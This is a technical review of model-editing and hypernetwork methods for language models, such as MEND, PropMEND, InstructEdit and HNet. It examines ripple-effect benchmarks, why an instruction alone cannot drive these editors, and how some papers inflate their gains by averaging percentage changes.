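Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests both facts that should change along with the edited one and nearby facts that should stay the same. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four of the six tests for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

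| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two steps, starting with the edited fact | The professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Two steps, ending with the edited fact | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject, which should not change | Prince's mother | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

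The other two tests use questions that give the subject another name, such as Prince Roger Nelson, and questions about siblings the model already knew. Accuracy with another name was at least 86.8% for every model and method, so the models applied the new fact much more reliably under another name than when a question required an extra step of reasoning.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the last row measures damage from the edits. After a MEND edit, the model still correctly answered only about a third of the questions about the same subject whose answers should not have changed. The kind of spillover that Mitchell and colleagues reported is evidently not rare, at least in this model.

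The models could draw many of these inferences when the new fact was in the prompt. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact beat ROME by more than 10 points on average on one model and by 29 on another. The weakness therefore seems to be in how the edits store a fact.

Edits may spread between facts with similar gradients rather than between facts that are logically connected. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compared the gradients of related facts and found that the more similar they were, the better an edit to one fact carried over to the other, with a correlation as high as 0.85. This fits the earlier calculation, where a gradient step on one question affects another through the product g · h. That product can be large for a fact that should stay the same and small for one that should change, which would explain both the spillover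 and the missing consequences.

How far a correction spreads also depends on which layers are edited. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a failure of ROME called "hopping too late", in which the model works out the intermediate step only in layers after the edited one. Spreading the edit over several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 points, nearly doubling it.

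### Training an editor on consequences

MEND's outer loss rewards the right answer to a paraphrase, so its editor never practises on consequences. PropMEND starts from a plain statement f and trains the editor on questions that follow from it. Its inner loss covers every word of the statement:

L_inner = −log p(f | θ)

Its edit loss in the outer loop averages over P of these questions:

L_edit = −(1/P) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, θ′)

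Here qᵢ is a question, aᵢ its answer and θ′ the edited weights. The locality loss stays the same. The questions are needed only during training. Someone making an edit later supplies just the statement, but it has to contain the correct new fact.

Liu and colleagues trained the editor on 3,686 edits from RippleEdits and tested it on 500 others. For almost a third of the questions, the answer appeared in the injected statement, and they scored these separately because a model can answer them by copying. On the remaining questions about implied facts, the complete version of PropMEND scored 22.4%, the same as putting the statement in the prompt. The unedited model scored 9.2%, and the next best editor, MEMIT, scored 12.7%. Ordinary training on the statement reached 76.0% on questions that allowed copying but only 7.8% on the others.

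PropMEND also raised accuracy from 27.7% to 35.4% on questions whose answers should not have changed and did not appear in the statement. The edits seem to have made the model better at this sort of question in general, so some of PropMEND's gain may have little to do with the injected facts.

Many RippleEdits questions concern obscure people, so a model can fail because it doesn't know the second fact. Liu and colleagues therefore built another dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, from 189 well-known entities and 38 relations, such as a country's currency or capital. Each statement connects an invented person or company to three real entities of the same type. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. A question might ask for the currency of the country where he was born.

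They trained the editor on 4,000 of these statements and tested it with entities, relations or both that were absent from its training. The base model had 1.5 billion parameters and already answered about 90% of the simple questions, such as what the currency of the United States is. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two-step questions.

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
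|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Statement in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

The outer loss accounted for most of the difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced the implied questions in that loss with paraphrases, in a version that edited fewer layers, accuracy on familiar entities and relations fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. An editor evidently learns to generalise as widely as its outer loop rewards.

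The editor also generalizes poorly beyond its training examples. The larger editor had 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edited, and was trained on 30,000 statements. It was almost perfect on familiar material but no better than the small editor on questions where both the entities and the relations were new. The same base model answered more than half of those questions correctly when the statement was in the prompt.

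The scores of about a third on new entities or new relations also warrant some caution. Each statement mentions three entities of the same type, so a model that chose one of them at random and then answered correctly would score about a third too.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, tested for this kind of guessing. They used SHINE, a hypernetwork that turns a text into a LoRA adapter, with an eight-billion-parameter base model. Their two-step questions combined a fact the model already knew with an invented one. With the invented fact in the prompt, the model got 80% or 83% right, depending on which fact came first. With the invented fact in the adapter, it got 3.1% or 0.25% right and nearly always stopped at the intermediate answer.

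When the adapter held the first fact and the prompt held the second, accuracy was 96%. Zheng and colleagues then added a parallel pair of facts with the same relations but different names, so that the model had to follow the right chain, and accuracy fell below 2%. The model had apparently been matching the relation in the question to the only available answer. PropMEND has not been tested this way, so its success on familiar relations is better evidence of real inference than its results on new ones.

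### Kinds of edit absent from training

New relations are still a fairly small change for an editor. In *InstructEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between whole editing datasets. An editor trained on ZsRE succeeded on 96.6% of ZsRE edits. The success rate on ZsRE was 56 points lower for an editor trained on CounterFact and 86 points lower for one trained on Recent, a set of newly added facts from Wikidata.

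InstructEdit uses MEND's architecture and identifies the kind of edit by putting a task name and a short description before the input. In the dataset ConvSent, where edits change a chatbot's attitude to a topic, the description is an instruction to sound positive or negative about that topic. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. The researchers selected ten for each dataset and had GPT-4 improve them using the editor's scores.

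InstructEdit still requires an edit pair, so it does not address edits described only in words. It computes the gradient of the loss on the target label and transforms it as MEND does. The task description can affect the editor only through the vectors u and δ, which change when the base model reads a longer input. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their "instructions" are descriptions of tasks, not instructions in the ordinary sense.

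MEND and InstructEdit were each trained on CounterFact, Recent and ConvSent combined, then tested on ZsRE, which was not in the training data. The values are percentages.

| Base model | Editor | Reliability | Paraphrases | Unrelated inputs | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | MEND | 40.8 | 31.2 | 94.8 | 45.1 |
| GPT2-XL | InstructEdit | 82.8 | 78.4 | 94.6 | 40.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | MEND | 77.0 | 67.9 | 90.1 | 58.6 |
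| LLaMA-2 7B | InstructEdit | 76.6 | 70.1 | 94.2 | 58.2 |

The description doubled reliability on GPT2-XL but did not improve it on the larger LLaMA-2, where it helped only a little with paraphrases and unrelated inputs. On LLaMA-2, MEND already transferred well to ZsRE without a description. The paper's main reported gain of 42 points therefore depends on the base model. Handling a new kind of edit also didn't improve results on implied facts. On GPT2-XL, InstructEdit scored below the unedited model's 47.1% on these facts.

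It is also unclear whether the editor uses the meaning of the descriptions. New descriptions of familiar datasets worked almost as well as the training descriptions, with reliability of 80.4% compared with 80.8% on CounterFact. The editor may be responding to their meaning, or it may be using them as labels to separate different kinds of edit. Zhang and colleagues did find that the editor's updates for different datasets overlapped less when it had descriptions. Testing the editor with a description of the wrong dataset would help settle the question.

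The held-out kind of edit was also not very different from those in training. ZsRE, CounterFact and Recent all concern facts about named subjects, and only ConvSent does not. Zhang and colleagues expect entirely new types of edit, such as edits across languages, to be harder.

None of these experiments tests a whole new task. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that future work might use MEND to relabel a whole class of images from one example, or to make a model produce toxic text less often after someone observes toxic outputs. Such changes could be as broad as learning to write titles, but the editor would still start from particular inputs and a loss on the model's outputs for them.

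## Why an instruction alone does not drive these editors

Mitchell and colleagues define a model editor as a function of an input, a target label, a loss and the base model's weights, plus the editor's own weights if it has any. If someone gives MEND an article and the instruction "Write a title for this article," the instruction can go into the input, as InstructEdit's task descriptions do, but the target label would be a title that nobody has written yet. Supplying a title would solve only part of the problem, because the editor's training and the usual tests are also designed for narrow corrections.

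### What a missing label takes away

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With the loss −log p(y|x), the rate at which the loss rises with the score zⱼ of class j is:

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − tⱼ

The error signal consists of the differences pⱼ − tⱼ, where pⱼ is the model's probability for class j, and tⱼ is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. Backpropagation carries this signal from the last layer to the earlier ones.

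| Right class | Error signal | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Raises the first score, lowers the others |
| Second | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | Raises the second score, lowers the others |
| Third | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | Raises the third score, lowers the others |

The input and the probabilities are the same in every row, so they cannot determine the update. The signals for the first and second class point in partly opposite directions (their dot product is −0.36), so a small step towards one answer makes the other less likely.

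Without a label, MEND cannot compute δ for the layers it edits. In a model that writes text, it also lacks the u vectors for the words of the title.

Averaging over the possible labels does not help, because the three signals cancel when weighted by the model's own probabilities. The first entry is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0, and the other two are also zero. Taking the most probable class as the label gives the signal in the top row, which only raises the probability of that class.

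An editor can work without the gradient. The condition-vector variant that Sinitsin and colleagues tested does not use it, and De Cao and colleagues trained a slower version of KnowledgeEditor without it. But both still take the target label as an input, and a zero-shot task does not provide one. A hypernetwork could be designed to take the instruction instead of the label, and its developers would then need labels only for the tasks used in training.

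A person could translate some instructions into a loss by hand. For example, "Do not use the word 'shocking'" could become a penalty on that word's probability, which ENN could use because its editing constraint can be any differentiable function of the weights. But there is no obvious formula for whether a text is a good title.

### An objective that rewards small changes

The locality loss penalises any change in the model's output on the sampled inputs, even a desirable one. For models that continue text, Mitchell and colleagues sampled these inputs from Wikipedia articles or web pages, which someone might want the model to write titles for. An update that made the model respond to articles with titles would change its output on nearly all of these inputs.

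MEND's training minimises 0.1 · L_edit + L_loc. Raising the probability of the right title from 5% to 90% lowers L_edit by about 2.9, which lowers the total by 0.29. If the same update changed the output on the sampled articles by an average KL divergence of 2, it would raise L_loc, and so the total, by 2. Training would therefore teach the editor to avoid such updates.

The edit loss does not fit a new task either. It rewards giving the same target label to every equivalent input, but each article needs its own title. An editor trained to apply one answer to similar inputs might give the first article's title to other articles, much as a model edited with MEND named "Opel" as the maker of the Golf and the F-150.

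Developers could change both losses by computing the edit loss on many articles with different titles and taking the locality inputs from other tasks. PropMEND, which trained its editor on the consequences of a fact, showed that changing the edit loss can widen what an editor learns. If the instruction stays in the prompt, it is also easy to specify which behaviour should change, because the model should write titles only when the prompt asks for one.

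Learning the new task would still conflict to some extent with preserving the model's existing behaviour, as in any further training. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish their work on this point from continual learning, where a model must learn entirely new behaviours without forgetting old ones.

### Practice on single corrections

Meta-learning prepares a system for new problems of the kind it was trained on, and these editors were trained on single corrections. They can perform worse even on a new set of facts, and writing titles is a much larger departure from their training. Zhang and colleagues reported that an editor trained on CounterFact had a reliability of 84.6% on that dataset, while editors trained on Recent or ZsRE scored about 25 points lower on it.

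Low scores on unfamiliar edits are not always due to the editor's training data, though. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the held-out ZsRE dataset, KnowledgeEditor succeeded on only 2.7% of edits to LLaMA-2. But it also succeeded on only 3.0% of CounterFact edits, which were in its training data, so it had evidently failed to learn to edit that model. The results on GPT2-XL are better evidence that training data matters, because KnowledgeEditor succeeded on between 34% and 53% of edits of the three kinds it had trained on, but on only 13.5% of the ZsRE edits.

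Methods without a trained editor can also struggle with a new kind of edit. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) tested several methods on changing a chatbot's attitude to a topic. Two of them, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, were designed for facts about named subjects. With Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's score fell from 59% after 1,000 edits to 43% after 10,000, and AlphaEdit's fell from 76% to 53%. The paper's own method, CoT2Edit, scored 87% and 85%, although this kind of edit was also new to it.

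More varied training should help. Zhang and colleagues found that InstructEdit became more reliable on unfamiliar edits as they added datasets to its training, and that balancing the amounts of data raised its reliability on such edits from 18% to 26%. Variety also seems to help with whole tasks. When Deb and colleagues trained an ordinary instruction-tuned model on 916 tasks instead of 306, it did better on held-out summarisation and title tasks, even though the smaller set resembled those tasks more closely. The results were similar when the two sets contained about the same amount of data, so the variety of tasks seems to matter in itself. Developers can therefore broaden the narrow training of existing editors, but they would need many tasks as well as many corrections.

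### Scores taken close to the edit

Edit success measures only whether an edit works on the edited input and its equivalents. Suppose someone edits a model to give the title "River Bursts Its Banks" to an article about a flood. The test would check whether the model gives this title to the same article and to rewordings of it. The model could score perfectly and still be unable to write a title for an article about an election. If the edit did teach the model to write titles for other articles, a locality test on those articles would count the improvement as damage.

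Deb and colleagues instead test each task on up to 100 different inputs and compare the outputs with reference answers. Researchers could test an editor the same way. An editor evaluated only with the usual scores may still have learned a task, but those scores cannot show whether it has.

Tests of direct answers may also miss some of what a factual edit achieves. Ye and colleagues report that even older editing methods produced edits that generalised fluently when they used the latest models as chatbots. They attribute this to the models' growing ability to combine an edited fact with other knowledge as they reason, which such tests don't capture. This is encouraging for factual corrections, but it does not show that an edit can teach a new task.

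### Using a worked example as the edit pair

The most direct way around the missing label is to compute a gradient from the worked example in Deb and colleagues' fullest instructions.

In their tests, the example went into the prompt and was often more useful than the description. They scored outputs with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences an output shares with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 81 tasks similar to those in training, the ordinary instruction-tuned model trained on 306 tasks scored 0.100 with a detailed description, 0.135 with one example and 0.120 with both. On the 33 held-out summarisation and title tasks, which were less familiar, it scored 0.110, 0.117 and 0.124. Adding the description to the example therefore raised the score only on the held-out tasks.

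Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared putting three examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on them in *SELF-GUIDE*. They tested a seven-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions on 11 tasks from Natural Instructions V2. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks was 33.2% with prompting and 45.0% with fine-tuning. On four text-writing tasks, fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, from 41.6 to 52.9 out of 100. A gradient from a few examples can evidently improve a model's performance on a task more than putting the same examples in the prompt.

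Much of this gain may come from learning what an answer should look like. On three of the classification tasks, between 65% and 98% of the prompted model's replies contained none of the permitted labels. Fine-tuning did worse than prompting on four of the 11 tasks. ROUGE-L was 4.7 and 6.1 points lower on two writing tasks, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72% in classifying film reviews and from 51.3% to 33.3% in classifying pairs of sentences. A model that always gives the same answer would score 33.3% if three labels were equally common, so the fine-tuned model had probably learned to repeat one label for the sentence pairs.

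Mitchell and colleagues suspected that edits to the large T5 models also served as "task specification". If so, an edit pair can affect a whole task despite the pressure to keep edits local, which would support the same reply. But they offered this as a possible explanation for low drawdown and did not test it, and the models had already been trained to answer questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses one example more deliberately. It first trains the model on that example to align it with a task, then trains it further on its own answers.

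A worked example therefore supplies the missing loss and gradient, and it may be enough to show the model what form of answer to give. However, training on the example is one-shot learning, so the model no longer learns the task from the description alone. The losses used to train the editor are also unchanged, so an editor trained like MEND would still tend to limit the change to inputs that resemble the example.

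### Letting the model label its own data

A model that can already follow the instruction to some extent can produce the missing labels itself. Return to the three classes, and suppose that without the instruction the model gives them the probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but with the instruction in its prompt it gives q = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If we use q as the target for the model without the instruction, the error signal is:

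p − q = (0.6, −0.6, 0)

A training step now lowers the first score and raises the second, even without a label. The training signal is no longer zero because the two sets of probabilities come from different prompts.

This method is called context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used it to train the effect of a fixed prompt into a model's weights. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied it to task instructions with an 11-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model answered an input with the instruction provided, and another copy learned to match that answer from the input alone.

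On ten tasks from Natural Instructions V2, the copy without instructions scored 9.0 on ROUGE-L before this training and 34.7 afterwards. The copy with instructions scored 43.4, so the training closed about three quarters of the gap. A more recent version, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), trains the copy without instructions on text it generated itself.

So an instruction can produce a gradient, provided that the model already responds to it usefully. Snell and colleagues treat the model's score with instructions as a general upper limit for this kind of training with a single prompt. The training lets the model do the task without the long prompt, which in their test reduced the number of tokens it had to process by a factor of 11. They also gave the model more than a description of the task. The instructions included two correct and two incorrect examples, and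 the model saw sample inputs before writing the practice inputs.

SELF-GUIDE shows that fine-tuning a model on labels it wrote itself can sometimes improve on prompting. Zhao and colleagues gave the model an instruction and up to three examples, had it write new inputs and answer them, removed pairs with unusual lengths or stray phrases, and fine-tuned it on the rest. Average accuracy on the classification tasks rose from 33.2% to 47.7%, and average ROUGE-L on the writing tasks rose from 41.6 to 59.4. Both averages were also higher than those from fine-tuning on the three real examples. However, fine-tuning on the real examples worked better for correcting the fluency of sentences, scoring 86.2 compared with 78.5.

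The method also has the same weakness as fine-tuning on real examples. Accuracy on the sentence-pair task again fell to 33.3%. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the model's mix of labels was from the correct mix and found a distance of 1.33 for this task, the same as for a model that always chooses one of three equally common labels.

If a model's single answer is unreliable, it can answer many times and use the most common answer as the label. In *TTPO* (2026), models trained on reasoning problems with these majority-vote labels performed as well as models trained with the true labels. After training on the unlabelled test problems, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 61.1, slightly above the 60.7 of a model twice its size without this training.

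Voting helps only if the model tends to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of three answers is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, these figures become 35% and 2%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error from sampling too few answers, which more votes reduce, from the error of preferring a wrong answer, which more votes cannot correct. Without outside supervision, there is generally no way to tell that the preferred answer is wrong, since the votes for it may be nearly unanimous.

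In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a wider group of methods that reward a model for its own confidence or consistency. All of them strengthen the model's initial preferences, as does the class in the top row of the three-class table. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell as training continued, although training on small datasets avoided this collapse. They also point out that voting needs answers that a program can extract and compare. A program can do this with the final number in a calculation, but a hundred attempts at a title might all be different, leaving no majority.

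For title writing, the model's own draft is therefore the most practical label. Using the draft as the target would give MEND a gradient, but MEND is trained to make edits that affect only the given input and its rewordings, in this case one article. The edit would achieve very little, because the model had already written that title from the instruction. Self-labelling is more useful with ordinary fine-tuning on many inputs, where no locality loss confines the change to one of them.

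### What remains of MAML without its inner step

MAML also depends on labels, because its inner loop needs K labelled examples of the new task. If K is zero, there is no loss from which to compute a gradient step, so the model has to attempt the task with the starting weights θ. Deb and colleagues therefore skip adaptation at test time and keep only MAML's training procedure.

Each round of that training draws two separate groups of tasks with their instructions, takes three gradient steps on one group, and then computes the outer loss on the other. The original MAML computes the outer loss on fresh examples of the same task used in the inner loop. In Deb and colleagues' version, the outer loss favours training on some tasks that also improves performance on others, which is closer to what an unseen task requires.

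MAML's outer loss measures the model's performance after the inner steps, but a model that isn't adapted at test time faces the new task without taking any. The algorithm printed in the paper seems to avoid this mismatch, because its outer update starts from the adapted weights instead of returning to θ. Deb and colleagues also omit the second derivatives to save memory, so if their code follows the printed algorithm, the procedure is very close to ordinary training that alternates between groups of tasks.

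The gains were correspondingly small. With the fullest instructions, MAML raised ROUGE-2 on the summarisation and title tasks from 0.124 to 0.127 after training on 306 tasks, and from 0.130 to 0.132 after training on 916. It beat standard training in nine of the 16 combinations of training set, test set and type of instruction.

Deb and colleagues also report an average improvement of 17% with the smaller training set, but they averaged the percentage changes on individual tasks. One task counted as a 226% gain because its score rose from 0.001 to about 0.003.

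They could have kept a small inner loop at test time, because their fullest instructions contained one labelled example per task. That is enough for a gradient step with K = 1, but they used the example only in the prompt.

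## Rebuilding an editor to read instructions

A hypernetwork that takes the instruction as its input can change a model's weights for a new task without a target label.

### Hypter: adapters from a description

*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (Ye and Ren, 2021) introduced Hypter, an early system of this kind. It was tested mainly on ZEST, a dataset from *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020) in which each task is a question about a type of document. One training task is the question "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" with about 20 paragraphs on different parks, each paired with its answer. At test time the model gets a new question, such as whether a park has fish that live in caves.

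Hypter's training has two stages. Ye and Ren first fine-tune BART, a pretrained text model, on all the training tasks, with the task description and the paragraph in the prompt. This is ordinary instruction tuning, and the resulting model is also their baseline. They then freeze this model and train the hypernetwork, which reads a description and outputs a small adapter for each layer. They insert the adapters, run the model on several paragraphs for the same question, and backpropagate the loss into the hypernetwork. Unlike MEND's edit loss, this loss covers several inputs with different answers, so it favors adapters that suit the whole task.

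The gains were small. Ye and Ren counted a test task as solved if the model's answers had a mean F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, above 90%. With BART-large, Hypter raised the share of solved tasks from 3.98% to 4.43%. This gain of 0.45 percentage points, which they report as a relative improvement of 11.3%, left more than 95% of the tasks unsolved. With the smaller BART-base, Hypter raised the share from 2.23% to 2.53%, but at a threshold of 75% it lowered the share from 7.03% to 6.72%.

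Each of these test results comes from one training run. On the development tasks, Ye and Ren averaged seven runs with BART-large and again found a gain of 0.45 points. The gain was statistically significant when they compared each run with its own baseline, even though the standard deviation between runs was 1.66 points. Adding ordinary adapters to the baseline did not help, so the gain does not come simply from giving the main model more weights.

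Hypter's advantage disappeared when Ye and Ren trained it on half of the tasks or fewer, or on half of the examples per task. The hypernetwork learns from whole tasks, so each task is in effect one training example, and a dataset that is large for the main model can be small for the hypernetwork. Ye and Ren also acknowledge that a larger pretrained model might generalise better, and they offer Hypter as an alternative for medium-sized models.

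### What changed in KnowledgeEditor

Deb and colleagues adapted KnowledgeEditor for a similar purpose. They were concerned that ordinary instruction tuning does not force a model to use its instructions, because the model can often lower the loss by relying on patterns in the inputs and outputs. Their hypernetwork, HNet, receives only the instruction and uses it to compute an update to the main model.

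The two update formulas for a weight matrix W are:

KnowledgeEditor: ΔW = σ(η) · (S ⊙ G + B)

HNet: ΔW = σ(η) · (S + B)

In both formulas, S and B are each the product of a column and a row of numbers, and σ(η) is the gate. KnowledgeEditor uses S to rescale the fine-tuning gradient G. HNet has no gradient, so S becomes a second added term like B. HNet's update to each matrix therefore has rank at most 2, and all the task information in that update must come from the few numbers HNet outputs for the matrix.

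| | KnowledgeEditor | HNet |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Question, present answer, new answer | Task instruction |
| Text encoder | LSTM without pretraining | Pretrained BART |
| Fine-tuning gradient | Yes | No |
| Main model during training | Frozen | Also learns |
| Training objective | New answer to the question, other outputs unchanged | Right outputs on the task's examples |
| Scope of an update | All later inputs | Inputs for one task |

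Reading an instruction takes more knowledge of language than reading a question and two short answers, which is a good reason to start from a pretrained encoder. HNet also passes on the encoder's information as a separate vector for each layer it changes, whereas KnowledgeEditor condenses its input into a single vector for the whole model. Using separate vectors raised ROUGE-2 from 0.119 to 0.128 in Deb and colleagues' comparison of settings. HNet worked best when it changed only the decoder, the half of BART that generates the output.

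HNet's training has no locality loss. KnowledgeEditor needs one because its change is permanent and could affect any later question. HNet computes a new update from each instruction and adds it to the shared weights, so an update for writing titles cannot disturb a question-answering task, which gets its own update. This removes the conflict between learning a broad task and preserving other outputs. However, the shared weights also change during training, and the loss does not preserve the main model's original behaviour. Editors normally freeze the main model. Deb and colleagues tried freezing it partly or completely, but got their best results by training all of it.

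### Training two networks in turn

Training both networks at once was unstable and took about twice the memory and computation. Deb and colleagues therefore freeze one network while the other learns, and switch every ten steps. While the main model is frozen, the loss can fall only if the hypernetwork produces better updates. This encourages the hypernetwork to use the instructions, although it could also lower the loss by giving every task the same helpful update. Giving it the instruction for a different task would show how much its updates depend on the instruction's meaning.

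The schedule made a small difference to the scores, raising ROUGE-2 from 0.127 to 0.128 with updates to the decoder. HNet also needs every batch to come from a single task, because each task has its own weights. Mixed batches would have improved the scores somewhat but made training much slower.

HNet-MAML trains the hypernetwork and the main model with the MAML procedure that Deb and colleagues had adapted for instructions. In each of three inner steps, the hypernetwork turns one task's instruction into an update to the main model, the main model runs on some examples, and the loss trains whichever network is not frozen. The outer step then uses a different task, as in Deb and colleagues' plain MAML.

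Both MAML versions leave out second derivatives, which may not have hurt their performance much. Finn and colleagues found that on an image-classification test, MAML performed nearly as well without second derivatives, and leaving them out made the computation about 33% faster. They concluded that most of MAML's benefit comes from taking the gradient at the adapted weights.

### The baseline and the test tasks

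The baseline follows Tk-Instruct, a model that *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced along with the collection that Deb and colleagues call Natural Instructions V2. Tk-Instruct is the language model T5 after ordinary instruction tuning, usually with a task definition and two correct examples before each input. Its largest version, with 11 billion weights, scored 9.9 ROUGE-L points higher than OpenAI's 175-billion-weight InstructGPT on 119 English tasks from categories absent from Tk-Instruct's training. Plain instruction tuning is therefore a strong baseline for any new method for unseen tasks.

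Deb and colleagues used the same training method but replaced T5 with BART-base, because the public versions of T5 had already been trained on supervised tasks. Removing non-English tasks left about 1,000, about 400 of which required the model to write text. The larger training set had 916 tasks of all kinds, and the smaller one had 306 writing tasks. They chose the 81 more familiar test tasks at random from the writing tasks. The 33 summarisation and title tasks were supposed to share no category with the training tasks or the other 81 test tasks.

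The separation was incomplete. The appendix lists five of the 33 tasks among the 81 too, and the 81 also served as a validation set. Wang and colleagues had also removed any training task that drew on the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English training tasks. A split by category does not rule out such shared texts. The overlap should affect all the methods similarly, so it casts more doubt on how new the tasks were than on which method did best.

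Each training task contributed up to 100 examples. The researchers compared four forms of instruction: a short description (about a sentence), a long description, one worked example, and the long description with the example. They removed any example that was too long for BART when combined with the fullest instructions, which eliminated some summarisation tasks. They scored answers mainly with ROUGE-2 because early in training the models often copied the prompt into their answers, which inflated ROUGE-L.

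The table shows ROUGE-2 on the 33 tasks with three of these forms.

| Training tasks | Instruction | Ordinary training | MAML | HNet | HNet-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 306 | Long description | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.102 |
| 306 | Example | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.119 | 0.116 |
| 306 | Both | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| 916 | Long description | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| 916 | Example | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
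| 916 | Both | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.137 |

HNet-MAML scored best with the fullest instructions, but these include a labelled example. The setting with only the long description is closest to the problem of a missing target label. In that setting, both hypernetwork versions did worse than ordinary training after 306 tasks and better after 916. The improvement after 916 is doubtful, because ordinary training's score is 0.1135 in the main results but 0.1305 in an appendix. If the appendix is right, ordinary training beat all three alternatives.

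### Where the 34% gain comes from

Deb and colleagues report that, with 306 training tasks and the fullest instructions, HNet-MAML improved on ordinary training by an average of 34% across the 33 tasks. The overall score rose from 0.1237 to 0.1306, or about 6%. As with plain MAML, the 34% is an average of the percentage changes on individual tasks.

On the task with the lowest starting score, writing titles for recipes, HNet-MAML's 132% gain raised the score by only about 0.001. On the task with the highest score, a 4.5% loss lowered it by about 0.027. Averaging the percentages gives the tiny gain almost thirty times as much weight as the much larger loss.

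Deb and colleagues divided the 33 tasks into three equal groups by the ordinary model's score to compare tasks of different difficulty. The last column below is calculated from the score and percentage they published for each task.

| Group | Ordinary training, mean ROUGE-2 | HNet-MAML, mean percentage change | HNet-MAML, mean change in ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.014 | +90.7% | +0.015 |
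| Medium | 0.066 | +13.3% | +0.010 |
| Easy | 0.258 | −1.6% | −0.003 |
| All | 0.113 | +34.1% | +0.007 |

Even the average gain on the hard tasks comes mostly from one of them, writing a title for a post from a Reddit forum. HNet-MAML raised ROUGE-2 on this task from 0.020 to about 0.137, a gain of 575%. Without this task, the average gain would be 42% instead of 90.7%. It also accounts for about half of the total rise in ROUGE-2 across all 33 tasks, and the mean score of the other 32 rises by only about 3%.

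The improvement on this task was large enough to matter to a user, and HNet without MAML improved nearly as much. Plain MAML lost 5% on it, so the hypernetwork seems responsible for the gain. However, the ordinary model did unusually badly on this task, and one training run can't show whether it would do so again. Across the 33 tasks, HNet-MAML improved results on 20, left two unchanged and made 11 worse, with a median change of about 5%.

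With ROUGE-L, the same kind of average falls from 34% to about 14% for HNet-MAML, and HNet alone does slightly better, at about 17%. MAML's contribution to the combined system therefore depends on the measure.

These averages can be misleading, most clearly on the 81 more familiar tasks. With 306 training tasks and the fullest instructions, HNet-MAML's reported average gain on them was 35%, but its overall score was 0.117, lower than the 0.120 for ordinary training.

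Grouping tasks by the ordinary model's score creates another problem. Some tasks end up in the hard group partly because that model happened to do badly on them, and some end up in the easy group partly because it happened to do well. A second ordinary model of the same quality, trained from a different random start, would tend to do better on the hard tasks and worse on the easy ones, and might therefore show some of the same pattern. The paper doesn't include this comparison and reports only one score for each combination, so the pattern is weak evidence that meta-learning helps specifically with hard tasks.

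Deb and colleagues claim an even larger benefit from instructions. They report that replacing the short description with the fullest instructions improved HNet-MAML by an average of 1,453% on the 33 tasks, compared with 250% for ordinary training. But the overall scores rose by 42% for HNet-MAML and 22% for ordinary training. Instructions still helped HNet-MAML more, partly because its starting score was lower (0.092 compared with 0.101).

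### Settings, familiar tasks and a larger model

The choice of settings could account for much of HNet's advantage. When Deb and colleagues compared versions of HNet, the version they adopted scored 0.1282, exactly its score on the 33 test tasks, so they seem to have chosen its settings on the same tasks they used to evaluate it. Five of the alternatives scored below ordinary training's 0.1237, including one that switched between the networks every 100 steps instead of every ten. Someone with a truly unseen task has no labelled test set for choosing settings.

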